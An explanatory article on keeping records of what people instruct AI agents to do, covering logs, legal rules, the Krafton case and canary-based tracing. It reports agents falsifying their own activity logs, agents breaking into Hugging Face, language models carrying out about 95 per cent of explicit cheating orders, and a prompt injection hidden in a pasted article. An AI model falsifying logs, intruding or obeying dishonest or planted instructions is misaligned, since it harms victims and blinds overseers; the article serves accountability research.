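# Recording the instructions people give to AI agents, so that those who order wrongdoing can be identified

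## What an instruction record is

An instruction record is a saved copy of what a person told an AI agent to do, along with the time the instruction was given and the account it came from. An AI agent is an AI system, usually a language model of the kind behind ChatGPT, that carries out a task by taking actions such as sending e-mails, buying things or posting on websites. People mostly direct agents by typing, so an order to do something dishonest usually exists as text on some computer, at least for a while. The proposal is to keep that text so that investigators can later find whoever ordered the wrongdoing. Most of the wrongdoing at issue is everyday dishonesty, such as fake reviews, padded insurance claims and income left off a tax return.

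Attribution means establishing who is answerable for an act by linking the act to an account, the account to a person, and the person to an order. A system has traceability if it keeps enough information for someone to do this afterwards.

The owner of a small online shop who wants better ratings might subscribe to a marketing agent from a software company, which pays an AI company to use the underlying model. The owner is the principal, the person or organisation that the agent acts for and takes instructions from. The software company is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work. The AI company is the provider, which runs the model and receives the text that goes into it. In an office, the deployer is often the principal's employer. A shop owner who sets up an agent alone is both deployer and principal.

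The AI companies use slightly different terms. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, counts Anthropic among Claude's principals, alongside "operators" (roughly, deployers) and "users". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a similar document, uses "developers" instead of "operators".

The owner could instead give the job to a human agent, say a part-time assistant. They could do this over coffee and leave no record except two people's memories. A model can act on a request, even a spoken one, only once it becomes data. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments on cheating through machines, and remark in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* that delegation to a machine "may leave more evidence than delegation to humans". They suggest that this might limit misconduct, but did not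 test it. Delegation to humans can also leave written evidence, since plenty of bosses put shady requests in e-mails, and a careful principal can type a hint to a model as easily as speak one to a person. A hint gives the principal plausible deniability, which means they can credibly deny that they intended or knew of the wrongdoing. But a typed hint survives word for word, along with whatever the principal typed before and after it.

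Text on a computer still needs a time and an account to be a record. In the format OpenAI describes, each message to a model has a role (OpenAI, developer, user, model or tool), some content and a few technical fields, but no time or account. Whoever keeps the record has to add both from somewhere else, such as the login system. The role doesn't prove who wrote a message, because a deployer's software can send any sequence of messages, including ones labelled as the user's. The provider may have the software's rewording of what the shop owner wrote, under the software company's account, while the owner's original words are on the software company's servers.

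### Where the order sits

By the time an agent acts, its instructions may have come from several people and several dates.

The oldest instructions are usually the deployer's standing instructions, which accompany every request, typically in a "system prompt" that the model receives before the conversation. Anthropic has Claude assume that the user may not be able to see them. If the software company's system prompt includes the line "use any method that raises the customer's ratings", a shop owner who asks for "help with our reviews" could get fake ones without wanting them. A record of only the owner's message would wrongly suggest that the owner was responsible, so the record has to include the standing instructions as they were worded at the time. Even the deployer may not have all of them, because OpenAI can insert its own system messages, which developers may not know about.

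Principals also give standing orders. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control and accountability in advanced AI, describes an agent as a one-time instruction that keeps running. The agent wakes on a schedule or a trigger, reads new information and acts, long after the person who gave the instruction has moved on. An order given in March can produce a fake review in November. The paper says the agent stores "the instruction, not the purpose", and proposes a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose in that owner's words, limited permissions and an expiry date. It cites a 2026 survey in which 82 per cent of organisations found agents running that nobody had approved, but treats the figure as rough; a vendor of control tools commissioned the survey. Such agents may have no recorded principal.

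An instruction record should include the principal's request and whatever the request refers to, because requests such as "same as last month" or "follow the attached plan" make no sense alone. It should also separate what the principal typed from what the principal pasted. OpenAI gives the example of a user who pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary. The article's last line is an instruction to search the user's e-mail for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The model should check with the user before doing this, but in a plain transcript the line is part of the user's message and looks like the user's order.

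Corrections matter because, under OpenAI's rules, a later message overrides an earlier one from the same level of authority. Suppose the shop owner orders fake reviews at 9:00 and writes "scrap that, e-mail our real customers instead" at 9:05. The owner is responsible for fake reviews that appear at 9:03, but any that appear at 9:30 are a malfunction. If the record lacked the second message or the times, nobody could tell these cases apart. When a conversation is too long for the model to process, ChatGPT cuts it down to the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not notice. Ideally, the record would therefore show both which messages the person sent and which ones reached the model.

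An instruction record also needs to include approvals. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant replies with a list (flights, three nights near Canary Wharf, a budget of $4,000) and asks whether to go ahead. The user's answer could be a single "yes". Nearly all the substance is in the assistant's proposal, so the record has to keep the proposal with the answer. OpenAI suggests storing the agreed limits in a "ScopeOfAutonomy" record, with fields for permitted tools, latest time, maximum cost and free-text details. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) likewise calls for a record of human approvals, overrides and corrections alongside the agent's actions. An approval may also be a setting, as when a programmer ticks "auto-apply code" once and is never asked again. OpenAI warns that constant requests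 for confirmation can train people to confirm everything, so a "yes" may not prove much.

Finally, agents give orders to other agents. When one copy of Claude directs several others, Anthropic has it act as their operator or user. The sub-agent that writes the shop's reviews may have received only "write 40 short, warm reviews in different voices" from another agent. At a minimum, the record needs to link that order to the human message behind it. The wording of the relayed order matters little if the owner spelled out the fraud, but otherwise it may show at which step the invented buyers were introduced.

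### What other records can and cannot show

People who discuss accountability for AI agents often have a different kind of record in mind, usually an action log, which records what the agent did. Some laws already require logs of AI systems. A good log lets an investigator establish which posts the agent made and when, but not necessarily what anyone had asked for. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a paper on software design, shows how easily a log can omit the instruction. The paper aims to link each action to the request that triggered it, but the log entries in its sample code hold a time, a session number, the action's name, the stage it had reached and the details of any error. An investigator might be able to trace the session number back to the request if someone had kept it.

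More ambitious designs would close this gap. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026) proposes a "provenance graph" that runs from the user's goal through planning steps, tool calls and approvals to the final action. This graph would contain an instruction record, but the paper lists building and standardising such graphs as future research.

Either kind of record is only as reliable as its protection against editing. *Who Can Say No?* reports that in July 2026 agents under evaluation falsified their own activity logs, and concludes that the system watching an agent should write the log, never the agent itself. A tamper-evident log also makes later changes detectable. A common technique, and one of the defences recommended in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), is to chain the entries so that each carries a short code that depends on the entry before it. If someone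 changes an old entry, the codes that follow no longer match. The people with a motive to edit instruction records include the principal and possibly the custodian, who holds the records and answers requests to see them.

A reasoning trace is different from an instruction record. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an investigator could use it to see how an agent got from a goal to a method. But it cannot settle what the principal wanted, because anything in it about the principal's wishes is the model's guess. It is also hard to get. OpenAI, for example, does not show the raw reasoning of some models to users or developers, partly for competitive reasons and partly because it may contain material that breaks the company's policies.

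*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends lasting agent identifiers that distinguish each running copy of an agent from identical copies and link it to its principal. A review site could then work out which agent posted a review and on whose behalf, but not what instructions the agent was given. A label on AI-made content, such as a visible notice or a hidden watermark, shows only that a machine produced the text. An honest customer's review would get the same label as one from an invented buyer if the customer had a chatbot tidy up the grammar.

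The shop owner example shows the differences most clearly. The owner can write either "post 40 five-star reviews from invented buyers" or "get our rating to 4.8 by Friday", and in this example the agent responds to both by posting 40 fake reviews.

| Kind of record | "Post 40 five-star reviews from invented buyers" | "Get our rating to 4.8 by Friday" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction record | The order to commit the fraud, with the owner's account and the time | A target and a deadline, with the owner's account and the time; no mention of fake reviews |
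| Action log | 40 posts under 40 names, with times | The same 40 posts |
| Reasoning trace | Working on how to vary the names and the style | Possibly the step where the agent settled on inventing buyers |
| Agent identifier | The marketing agent's ID, with a link to the shop | The same |
| Label on AI-made content | A mark on each review that a machine wrote it | The same |

An investigator with only the action log, the identifier and the labels could not tell these two owners apart. The instruction record distinguishes them, but it doesn't show who thought of the fraud in the second owner's case. That owner gave a vague goal, an instruction that specifies a result and leaves the means to the agent. Köbis and colleagues found that people cheat more when they can instruct a machine this way. They also cite a real tool, sold as a help for writing reviews, that drew an official sanction for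 turning users' vague guidance into specific false claims.

### The die-roll task

Many experiments on dishonesty use the same game. In *Lies in Disguise* (2008), Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi had students in Zurich roll a die in private and report the number. A report of 1 to 5 earned that many Swiss francs and a 6 earned nothing. Individual lies could not be detected, but honest reports would have spread evenly over the six numbers, so the surplus of well-paid reports showed how much the group had lied. About 39 per cent seemed to be honest and about 20 per cent lied as far as they could, while others lied without claiming the maximum. *Preferences for Truth-telling*, by Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, pooled 90 papers using such tasks, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries, and found that people passed up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Köbis and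 colleagues showed participants ten rolls on a screen and paid one to six cents per roll, according to the number reported. The researchers could therefore identify each lie, which tends to make people more honest. The ten rolls added up to 35, so honest reports paid 35 cents and ten reported sixes paid 60. In the delegated versions, the participant tells an agent how to report. One instruction, quoted in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on the study, ended "please cheat for the maximum". Another participant, according to Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), told the machine to do what it thought was right, but added "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

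## The case for keeping instructions, and the rules that already require it

To curb dishonest use of AI agents, people could try to make the agents refuse or go after whoever gives the orders. Refusal alone looks weak so far. Köbis and colleagues gave human agents and four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) instructions that asked for outright cheating. The humans carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of them, even though refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 95 per cent in the die-roll task and about 60 per cent in a tax task, where participants declared their earnings and 35 per cent of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Adding a warning to the prompt usually helped. The most effective warning was a flat ban on misreporting, written for the specific task and added to the principal's message. That isn't practical when nobody knows the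 next task in advance. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often.

A human agent who gets a dishonest order can also talk about it later. The shop owner's part-time assistant might refuse to invent customers, or might invent them and then tell the review site who asked. When a model simply complies, the text of the order is the closest substitute for a witness.

### Six premises

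The argument for keeping instructions needs six things to be true:

1. Someone records the instruction.
2. An investigator can link the record to a person.
3. Someone actually looks at the record.
4. The record shows an order to do wrong.
5. People who expect all this order less wrongdoing.
6. The gain exceeds the cost.

The first four must all hold for an investigator to reach the guilty person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each holds in 80 per cent of cases, independently of the others. Investigators would then succeed about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). If they opened only one record in twenty, the figure would drop to about 2.6 per cent (0.8³ × 0.05). At that rate, even perfect logs, perfect identification and fully explicit orders would raise it only to 5 per cent.

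The case for keeping instructions assumes that someone will look at them, which is probably its weakest premise for everyday dishonesty. A company will pay lawyers to search for evidence in a dispute over millions, but hardly anyone will do that for a fake review of a toaster. Something has to trigger the search, such as a complaint, a tax audit or a lawsuit. Scanning all instructions automatically would remove the need for a trigger, but having a machine read everyone's instructions would make the drawbacks much greater.

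The record can also fail to identify who gave an instruction, for instance when several employees share a login. For purchases, signed payment authorisations are one attempt to establish this in advance.

### Three benefits

Supporters of record-keeping can have three different benefits in mind, and these don't stand or fall together.

Identifying the guilty requires the first four premises but not deterrence. If a review site complains about 40 reviews from invented customers and the software company still has the shop owner's order, the owner can be caught whether or not they knew the company kept orders. But catching one shop owner removes only those 40 reviews and perhaps leads to a fine, and someone has to do the work again for the next shop.

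To clear an innocent person, the record has to show that they gave no order to do wrong, which is a different requirement from the fourth premise. This is harder to establish because the record must be complete. Suppose an agent pads an employee's expense claim. The employee's only message was "file the receipts in this folder", and the employer's standing instructions included "maximise reimbursements". The record clears the employee, provided that nobody has removed a message and the employee didn't give the agent an order by some other route. It is easy to get someone to look at the record, though, because the accused person has a strong reason to produce it. They could keep their own copy, but others would then want proof that they hadn't edited it.

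Once most people can produce a record of their instructions, innocent people who don't have one start to look suspicious, even if they just used software that doesn't keep conversations.

Deterrence depends on what people believe about the records. Even excellent records won't deter a principal who thinks that chats vanish when the window closes, and a principal who wrongly thinks that somebody reads everything may behave well even if no records are kept. But people notice when nobody ever gets caught, so the belief probably has to be partly true to last. In cases like fake reviews, where each act is minor and there are far too many to investigate, most of the gain from keeping records would have to come from deterrence.

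The fifth premise has a gap, though. People who expect to be traced might order less wrongdoing, but they might instead order the same amount in vaguer words, or switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company receives the text. In either of the last two cases, the records would show less wrongdoing even though the number of fake reviews had not fallen.

As for the last premise, the burdens fall on everyone who types to an agent, most of whom are honest, while the benefits go mainly to victims of dishonesty and people facing false accusations. Storing everyone's instructions would be hard to justify if it only identified a few offenders, but might be justified if it noticeably reduced cheating. The case for keeping records by default therefore depends heavily on deterrence. Keeping them for a particular firm or dispute is easier to defend.

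### Who has proposed what

Few people have proposed recording instructions specifically to identify those who order wrongdoing. Köbis and colleagues mention evidence only in passing, and their recommendations are mostly about design. They say people who delegate a task to a machine should always have the option of doing it themselves, which 74 per cent of the participants said they would prefer in future. They also say designers should avoid interfaces that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know what the machine would do.

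The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a statement of research priorities in AI safety with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on the risks of agents sets out ten principles, including "traceable identity" and "auditability". Under the first, people should be able to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. Under the second, developers should log an agent's inputs, tool use, outputs and reasoning so that authorised people can reconstruct events. Instructions are inputs, so a developer who followed the second principle would keep them.

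However, the companion report calls for logs for a different purpose, mainly to respond to incidents in which an agent malfunctions or an attacker takes control of it. In the fake-review case, the agent worked properly and did what the owner asked.

Earlier proposals had the same slant. As Bengio and colleagues recount, OpenAI's 2023 paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* called for an "action ledger" that would let users check what an agent had done without having to approve every step. Because the ledger is meant for the user, a dishonest shop owner would be the one checking the record of their own fraud. Google's approach to secure agents does include inputs in the log, and it treats the log as a target for attackers because it contains sensitive material. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, which Bengio and colleagues also cite, is closer to the present proposal because it describes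 outside systems that would attribute actions to particular agents or to their principals.

Most of the designs let principals monitor their agents. Outsiders could use much of the same machinery to monitor principals, but principals must then no longer be free to delete the log.

### What existing rules cover

Some organisations already have to keep records that could include instructions to AI, mainly under the logging duties in the EU's AI Act, the rules for financial firms and the laws on public records.

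| Rule | Who must keep records | What they must keep | For how long | Does it cover the instruction? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Companies that market high-risk AI systems, and professional users of them | Automatic logs of "events" | At least six months | Only if the system's makers choose to log it |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17a-4 | Brokers and dealers | Business communications, including internal ones | Three years | Yes, if a prompt is a communication |
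| EU investment-services law (MiFID II) | Investment firms | Communications about client orders and the firm's own trades | Five years, or seven if the regulator asks | Perhaps, for instructions about those trades |
| US Federal Records Act | Federal agencies | Information that documents their decisions and business | Depends on the type of record | Yes, if the prompt documents official business |
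| UK Freedom of Information Act | Nobody; it gives the public a right to see what authorities hold | Nothing | No set period | Yes, if the authority still has it |

#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties, which seem the closest match, don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Most systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, but those meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

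The bigger limitation is that the Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. Agents that write product reviews or fill in people's insurance claims or tax returns aren't high-risk, so even in December 2027 the Act won't require logs for most of the dishonesty at issue here.

The Act also uses "provider" and "deployer" differently from the previous section. A provider develops an AI system and markets it under their own name, and a deployer uses the system under their own authority. In the shop example, the software company would be the provider and the shop owner the deployer. The definition of "deployer" on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page excludes personal, non-professional use. A person who has an agent falsify their own tax return would therefore not be a deployer, and Article 26 would not require them to keep logs.

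Systems that do fall under the Act need not log the instructions they receive. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to automatically record "events" that help people spot risks, notice substantial changes to the system, follow its performance after sale and monitor its operation. These purposes don't include identifying the person who gave a dishonest order.

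The Act specifies what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as face recognition. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. An investigator could therefore learn who checked a match, but not necessarily who asked for the search or why. A prompt would fit the Act's definition of "input data", which is data that a system receives and bases its output on, but the Act doesn't generally require logs to include it.

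In practice, logs often contain more than this minimum. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* describes current logging as typically covering inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. It argues that this is still too little for high-risk work shared by people and AI, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercised. For attribution, a log of inputs would at least contain the order, but it might not show who was supposed to check the result.

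The retention period is short as well. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the text reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* page. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Both periods are subject to other laws, especially data protection law. If a standing order from March leads to a fake review in November, a company that deletes its logs after six months will have the review but not the order. The delay can be longer with tax returns, which authorities often examine years after they are filed.

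The July 2026 amendment also gave the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, the power to order operators it supervises to preserve data. Such an order could in principle cover instructions that a company would otherwise delete. But the Office may use this power only to check compliance with the AI Act, and it may use the data it collects only for that purpose. A consumer regulator investigating fake reviews would need its own legal power.

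#### Financial firms

The financial rules are much closer to a requirement to keep instructions, because they apply to what people write to each other. SEC Rule 17a-4 requires US brokers to keep the communications they send and receive in the course of their business, including internal memos, even if nobody suspects wrongdoing. US regulators enforce these duties, and have fined firms whose staff did business on messaging apps that the firms didn't record.

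The rule was written long before chatbots, and there are reasonable arguments for and against counting a prompt as a communication. An employee who asks a chatbot to shorten a paragraph is using it much like a word processor, and nobody expects a broker to save every draft and keystroke. There may also be no second person involved, which is a bit odd for a communication. But a broker who types "sell the client's bonds before noon" to an agent is doing what brokers used to do by messaging a colleague. It would be strange to let the firm throw away that instruction when it would have to keep the same message to a colleague.

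The second argument gets stronger as models do more. A useful test might be whether the prompt causes anything beyond text appearing on the employee's screen. Most instructions to agents would meet that test, but many ordinary chatbot questions wouldn't. Requests for advice would still be hard to classify, because an employee can ask how to mislead a client and then do it personally.

The EU's rule for investment firms is narrower and mainly covers communications about trades. It seems to cover an instruction to an agent to place a client's order, but probably not an instruction to write a misleading advertisement, although other rules on marketing records may apply to that. Under the AI Act, banks and similar firms must keep the logs of their high-risk systems with the documents that financial law already requires, so they may have to keep some logs for much longer than six months.

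A whole industry already keeps its employees' messages for years, which makes it more plausible that someone would record the instructions given to an AI agent. But these firms are regulated, have compliance departments, and know in advance that somebody may ask for the records, none of which is true of a small online shop.

#### Public officials

Under public-records law, whether something must be kept depends mostly on its content. The US Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions and essential business, whatever the format. An official who asks an AI agent for a synonym wouldn't create such a record, but one who tells it to reject a group of grant applications very plausibly would, because nobody could explain the decision without the instruction. The agency must then keep the instruction for as long as the schedule for that kind of record requires.

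The UK's Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask for information that a public authority holds, but it doesn't set rules for what the authority must keep. In 2025 the magazine *New Scientist* used the Act to obtain ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. He had asked, among other things, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The release showed that an official's conversations with a chatbot can be made public under the Act.

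The Act makes it an offence to destroy information in order to block a request that someone has already made. The offence does not cover deleting a conversation before anyone asks for it, so an official with something to hide could delete it early, unless another rule requires the department to keep it.

Freedom-of-information laws help get records examined, because journalists and campaigners will search them for free. That approach would be hard to extend to private principals, since few people would accept a right for any stranger to read a shop owner's instructions to an AI agent.

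### The Krafton case

The Delaware Court of Chancery's decision of 16 March 2026 in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* shows how useful an AI conversation can be as evidence and how easily it can disappear.

Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million, plus an earnout of up to $250 million if the studio's revenue was high enough. The two founders and the studio's chief executive, Ted Gill, kept operational control, and Krafton could dismiss them only for cause. In spring 2025, Krafton's finance team projected that the studio's next game, *Subnautica 2*, would trigger an earnout payment of about $192 million. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, thought the company had overpaid and feared looking like a "pushover".

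On 2 June a colleague warned Kim over Slack that dismissing the studio's leaders for cause wouldn't get rid of the earnout. Kim then turned to ChatGPT. That conversation is gone, and Kim admitted at trial to deleting relevant ChatGPT logs. The gist of the answer survived because Kim complained about it to the same colleague: "Now, chatgpt starts to answer that it is difficult to cancel the earn-out."

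A later ChatGPT answer survived because Kim shared it with Krafton's head of strategy. It set out what to do if the two sides couldn't agree on the earnout. ChatGPT recommended telling fans that quality came first, securing the right to publish the game on Steam (the biggest PC store for the studio's games), preparing material for a legal defence and logging all communications.

The court found that Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month. It took control of publication on Steam and posted a message to fans that falsely said the founders were considering an invitation to lead the game's development again. On 1 July it sent dismissal letters to the founders and Gill, and the only reason it gave was that they intended to release the game too early. After the studio's former shareholders sued, Krafton switched to other reasons. The court rejected these as pretexts,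 put Gill back in charge and extended the earnout period by the length of his absence. It left damages for a later phase.

The ChatGPT material probably mattered less than the headlines suggest. The court also had Slack messages in which the head of strategy suggested to Kim that it might be easier "to just do a takeover", and Kim replied, "Set a date." Another Krafton employee had told a colleague that people seemed to be looking for excuses not to pay. A judge could plausibly have reached the same result without the ChatGPT material. The surviving plan did add a link between the steps, since Kim had read a list of moves in early June and Krafton then made most of them.

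The case is therefore good evidence that a record can help show what a principal wanted, but weaker evidence that keeping records would catch everyday cheats. The parties were fighting over as much as $250 million, and the trial record ran to 1,538 exhibits. Nobody will search a small shop's messages that thoroughly. Kim was also able to delete the first conversation, and the court might never have learned of ChatGPT's replies if he hadn't mentioned the conversation to a colleague.

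*Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies*, a commentary on the decision by the law firm Sidley, warns that opponents in a lawsuit may be able to demand executives' prompts. Legal privilege, which keeps many conversations between lawyers and clients out of court, may not protect an executive's conversation with a chatbot if the executive was not seeking advice from a lawyer.

However, Kim asked ChatGPT for advice, and people at Krafton carried it out, so the conversation is a different kind of evidence from an instruction to an agent. Asking how to get out of an expensive contract is not wrong in itself, and companies often ask their lawyers such questions. ChatGPT, not Kim, also wrote the most damaging words in the plan. To connect those words to Kim, the court needed to know that he had passed the plan on and that Krafton had acted on it.

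With an agent, less of that work would be necessary. If Kim had typed "lock the studio out of Steam" to an agent with the right access, that instruction would have shown what he wanted and also started the lockout. But he could instead have typed "make sure we don't have to pay the earnout", and the plan would again have come from the machine.

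## Tracing an act back to the person who ordered it

When 40 suspicious reviews appear, the review site can see the posts, the names on them, the times and perhaps some network addresses. None of this shows which company's model wrote the reviews or which customer was using it. The AI company has the text that went into the model and the account that sent it, but it can't see what the agent did on other websites, and it has no reason to pick the conversation that produced the reviews out of millions.

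Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) call this the "observability gap" in *Who Owns This Agent?*. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events but still did not know which model was behind it (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The answer came four days after that disclosure, when OpenAI, investigating odd behaviour by agents in one of its own tests, found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced during its separate investigation.

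Investigators can already combine platform records, payment trails and court orders to trace a single act to the person who ordered it, as Chocron and colleagues acknowledge. But each case needs its own investigation across several companies, so tracing everyday dishonesty is practical only if these investigations become much cheaper.

### The four links

An investigator has to connect the act to a session (one continuous run of the agent), the session to an account, the account to a person, and the person to an order.

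Connecting the act to a session is usually the hardest part, because different companies hold the records of each. An action log can show the connection, but only if the investigator knows whose log to ask for.

Once someone has found the session, the provider can easily look up the account, since it bills by account. But the account may not be the principal's. In the shop example, it belongs to the software company, which may have thousands of customers. Only that company's records can show which customer's session it was.

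An account comes with an e-mail address, and a paid one with payment details, so investigators can often use these to find a name. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, discusses what Forbes called the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data. It came from an investigation of child-abuse websites. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* recounts that the suspect had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT. The prompts seemed to have nothing to do with the alleged crimes, but according to heise's *Precedent*, investigators demanded the names, addresses and payment data of the account behind them, along with its other conversations. So investigators have already tried to find an account from a piece of text, but they had the prompts, whereas a review site has only what the agent wrote.

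The last step, connecting the person to an order, requires a complete record of the instructions and some evidence of who typed them. The order may also be a vague goal, which is a separate problem.

In many everyday cases, the investigator already knows who the person is. A tax authority knows whose return it is examining, and an insurer knows who filed the claim. They need only the person's account and what the person typed, though they still have to know which AI provider to ask. The FBI also started with a known suspect when it served xAI with a warrant for the suspect's prompts to Grok, the company's chatbot. Stanford CIS (2026) contrasts this case with the ChatGPT warrant.

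The shop that benefits from fake reviews is the obvious suspect, but a marketing firm may have posted them without telling the owner, or a rival may have posted them to get the shop punished.

### Searching the provider's logs for a planted signal

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to get from an act to an account without knowing the provider or the suspect in advance. It relies on the fact that an agent has to read things in order to act, and that whatever it reads usually passes through the provider's model. The protocol has four steps:

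1. An authorised party, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive signal in content that the agent will read. The paper calls this signal a canary.
2. The authorised party notes when the agent read the content, and sends the signal and a narrow time window around that moment to each participating provider.
3. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that window for the signal.
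4. A provider that finds a match returns a ranked list of candidate sessions, or acts on the match itself, for example by warning the customer or suspending the account.

The simplest signal is a code, such as a reference number that a review site changes on every copy of its review form and stores with the review. If a provider finds that number in a session from the same minute, the site can link the review to that session. The provider runs the search itself, so the site never sees anyone else's conversations.

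Only the provider knows which customer ran which session, so a signal meant to trace an act to the person who ordered it has to go into the provider's logs. A watermark in AI-written text couldn't do this, because it leaves the model with the text.

However, a code may not reach the model intact, because a phone agent may mishear it or a web agent may summarise the page before the model sees it. For such cases the researchers use properties of the content, such as a caller's mood or a page's layout, instead of exact characters. Each property is common, so the authorised party secretly picks several from a longer list and includes them all. The provider runs a classifier over the sessions in the window and reports those that show enough of the chosen properties.

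The researchers tested the idea on synthetic twelve-turn conversations about everyday topics and on web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They also tested it on hacking exercises in which an agent built on a small open model tried to break into fifteen practice websites.

Exact codes worked almost perfectly when the operator (the person or company running the agent) didn't interfere. The researchers recovered every code they placed in a conversation or in a practice website's responses. On ordinary web pages, the result depended on where they put the code. Codes in visible text mostly survived simple page-cleaning software, but survived less often when another language model extracted the content first.

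The results for properties were also good, but there were more false matches. The figures below are for five planted properties. The provider had to find at least three of them in conversations and at least four in the other two settings.

| Setting | Marked items found | Unmarked items wrongly matched | Unmarked items tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 180,000 |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | About 200,000 |
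| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% | 150 |

The false-match rate applies to every session the provider searches, so even a low rate can flag many innocent conversations. If 10,000 conversations are active in the window, a rate of 1.5 per cent would flag 150 innocent conversations alongside the guilty one. At the web-page rate, it would be 1,060. Using a stricter threshold on web pages, which required all five properties to match, cut false matches to 2.0 per cent but also cut detection to 86.3 per cent. A second round with freshly chosen properties would help more. If false matches in the two rounds were independent, only two or three of the 150 innocent conversations would match both times. They probably wouldn't be fully independent, since a customer whose chats look suspicious once may well look suspicious again.

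A match on properties is therefore only a lead, and nobody should be fined on that basis. A match on a long random code is much stronger evidence, because such a code almost never appears by chance.

The results may also be somewhat worse in practice. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have helped the classifier tell them apart. The researchers also used their own test data, so the figures don't show how well the search would perform on a large provider's real traffic.

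The method has limits that better classifiers won't fix. Somebody must put the signal where the agent will read it. This is easy if the agent answers messages, but otherwise the authorised party has to guess where the agent will go next and plant the signal there beforehand. A wrong guess gives no match, which is at least better than a false match. Also, if a site discovers fake reviews a month after they were posted, the search can work only if the agent read something unique at the time, the site kept a copy, and the provider still has its logs. A site could easily meet the first two conditions by printing a unique number on every form.

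Operators who don't want to be found can deliberately interfere with the method, which defeats exact codes fairly easily. Planted properties held up better, but interference still reduced detection, most of all in conversations. It also tended to make the agents worse at their tasks, since the planted properties are part of the information an agent works from.

An act can't be traced this way if the agent's model runs entirely on the operator's own machines. Chocron and colleagues expect many operators, even malicious ones, to keep using hosted models because they are more capable and easier to use. That is persuasive for hacking but less so for fake reviews, which a modest model on a laptop can write well. Most shop owners probably won't bother to set one up, but a firm that sells fake reviews might.

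### Creating the link in advance

The alternative is to make agents carry proof of who they work for. No one then has to search for the account, but this works only if the agents and the sites and shops they deal with all use the same scheme.

The simplest tool for tracing an act is an agent identifier. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) give each agent a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent signs its requests with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The agent's identifier is computed from the public key, so an agent can't simply choose another agent's identifier. The organisation behind the agent issues a certificate that ties the identifier to the organisation and to a role. A review site that required such certificates would know at once that the software company's agent had posted the reviews, but not which shop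 owner was involved, because the certificate doesn't name a person.

The design can also tie an agent to its standing instructions. The certificate authority stores a fingerprint of the approved system prompt, and a mismatch shows that someone has changed the prompt. In simulated attacks with an altered system prompt, models refused only 27 per cent of the time, but the fingerprint check stopped every attempt. A stored fingerprint could also help show which version of the deployer's instructions an agent was running when it did wrong. This depends on accurate reports from the machine running the agent.

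Identifiers work badly against agents that pretend to be human, such as a fake reviewer posing as a customer. A site can turn away agents without a certificate only if it can tell that they are agents. A planted code works whether or not the site can tell.

#### Signed authorisations

Payment companies have gone further, because they need to know whether a customer approved a purchase. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, a login-standards group, points out that existing systems assume a human is at the checkout and offer little verifiable evidence of what an absent customer wanted.

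Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) tries to supply this evidence with signed "mandates". Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the shopping agent drafts a structured statement of what it may buy and how it may pay. The user reads and approves it on a screen that ordinary software controls, so no language model can alter what the user sees. The shop checks one mandate for the purchase, and the payment companies check another for the payment. Both contain a code computed from the shop's signed checkout, so nobody can later attach them to a different basket.

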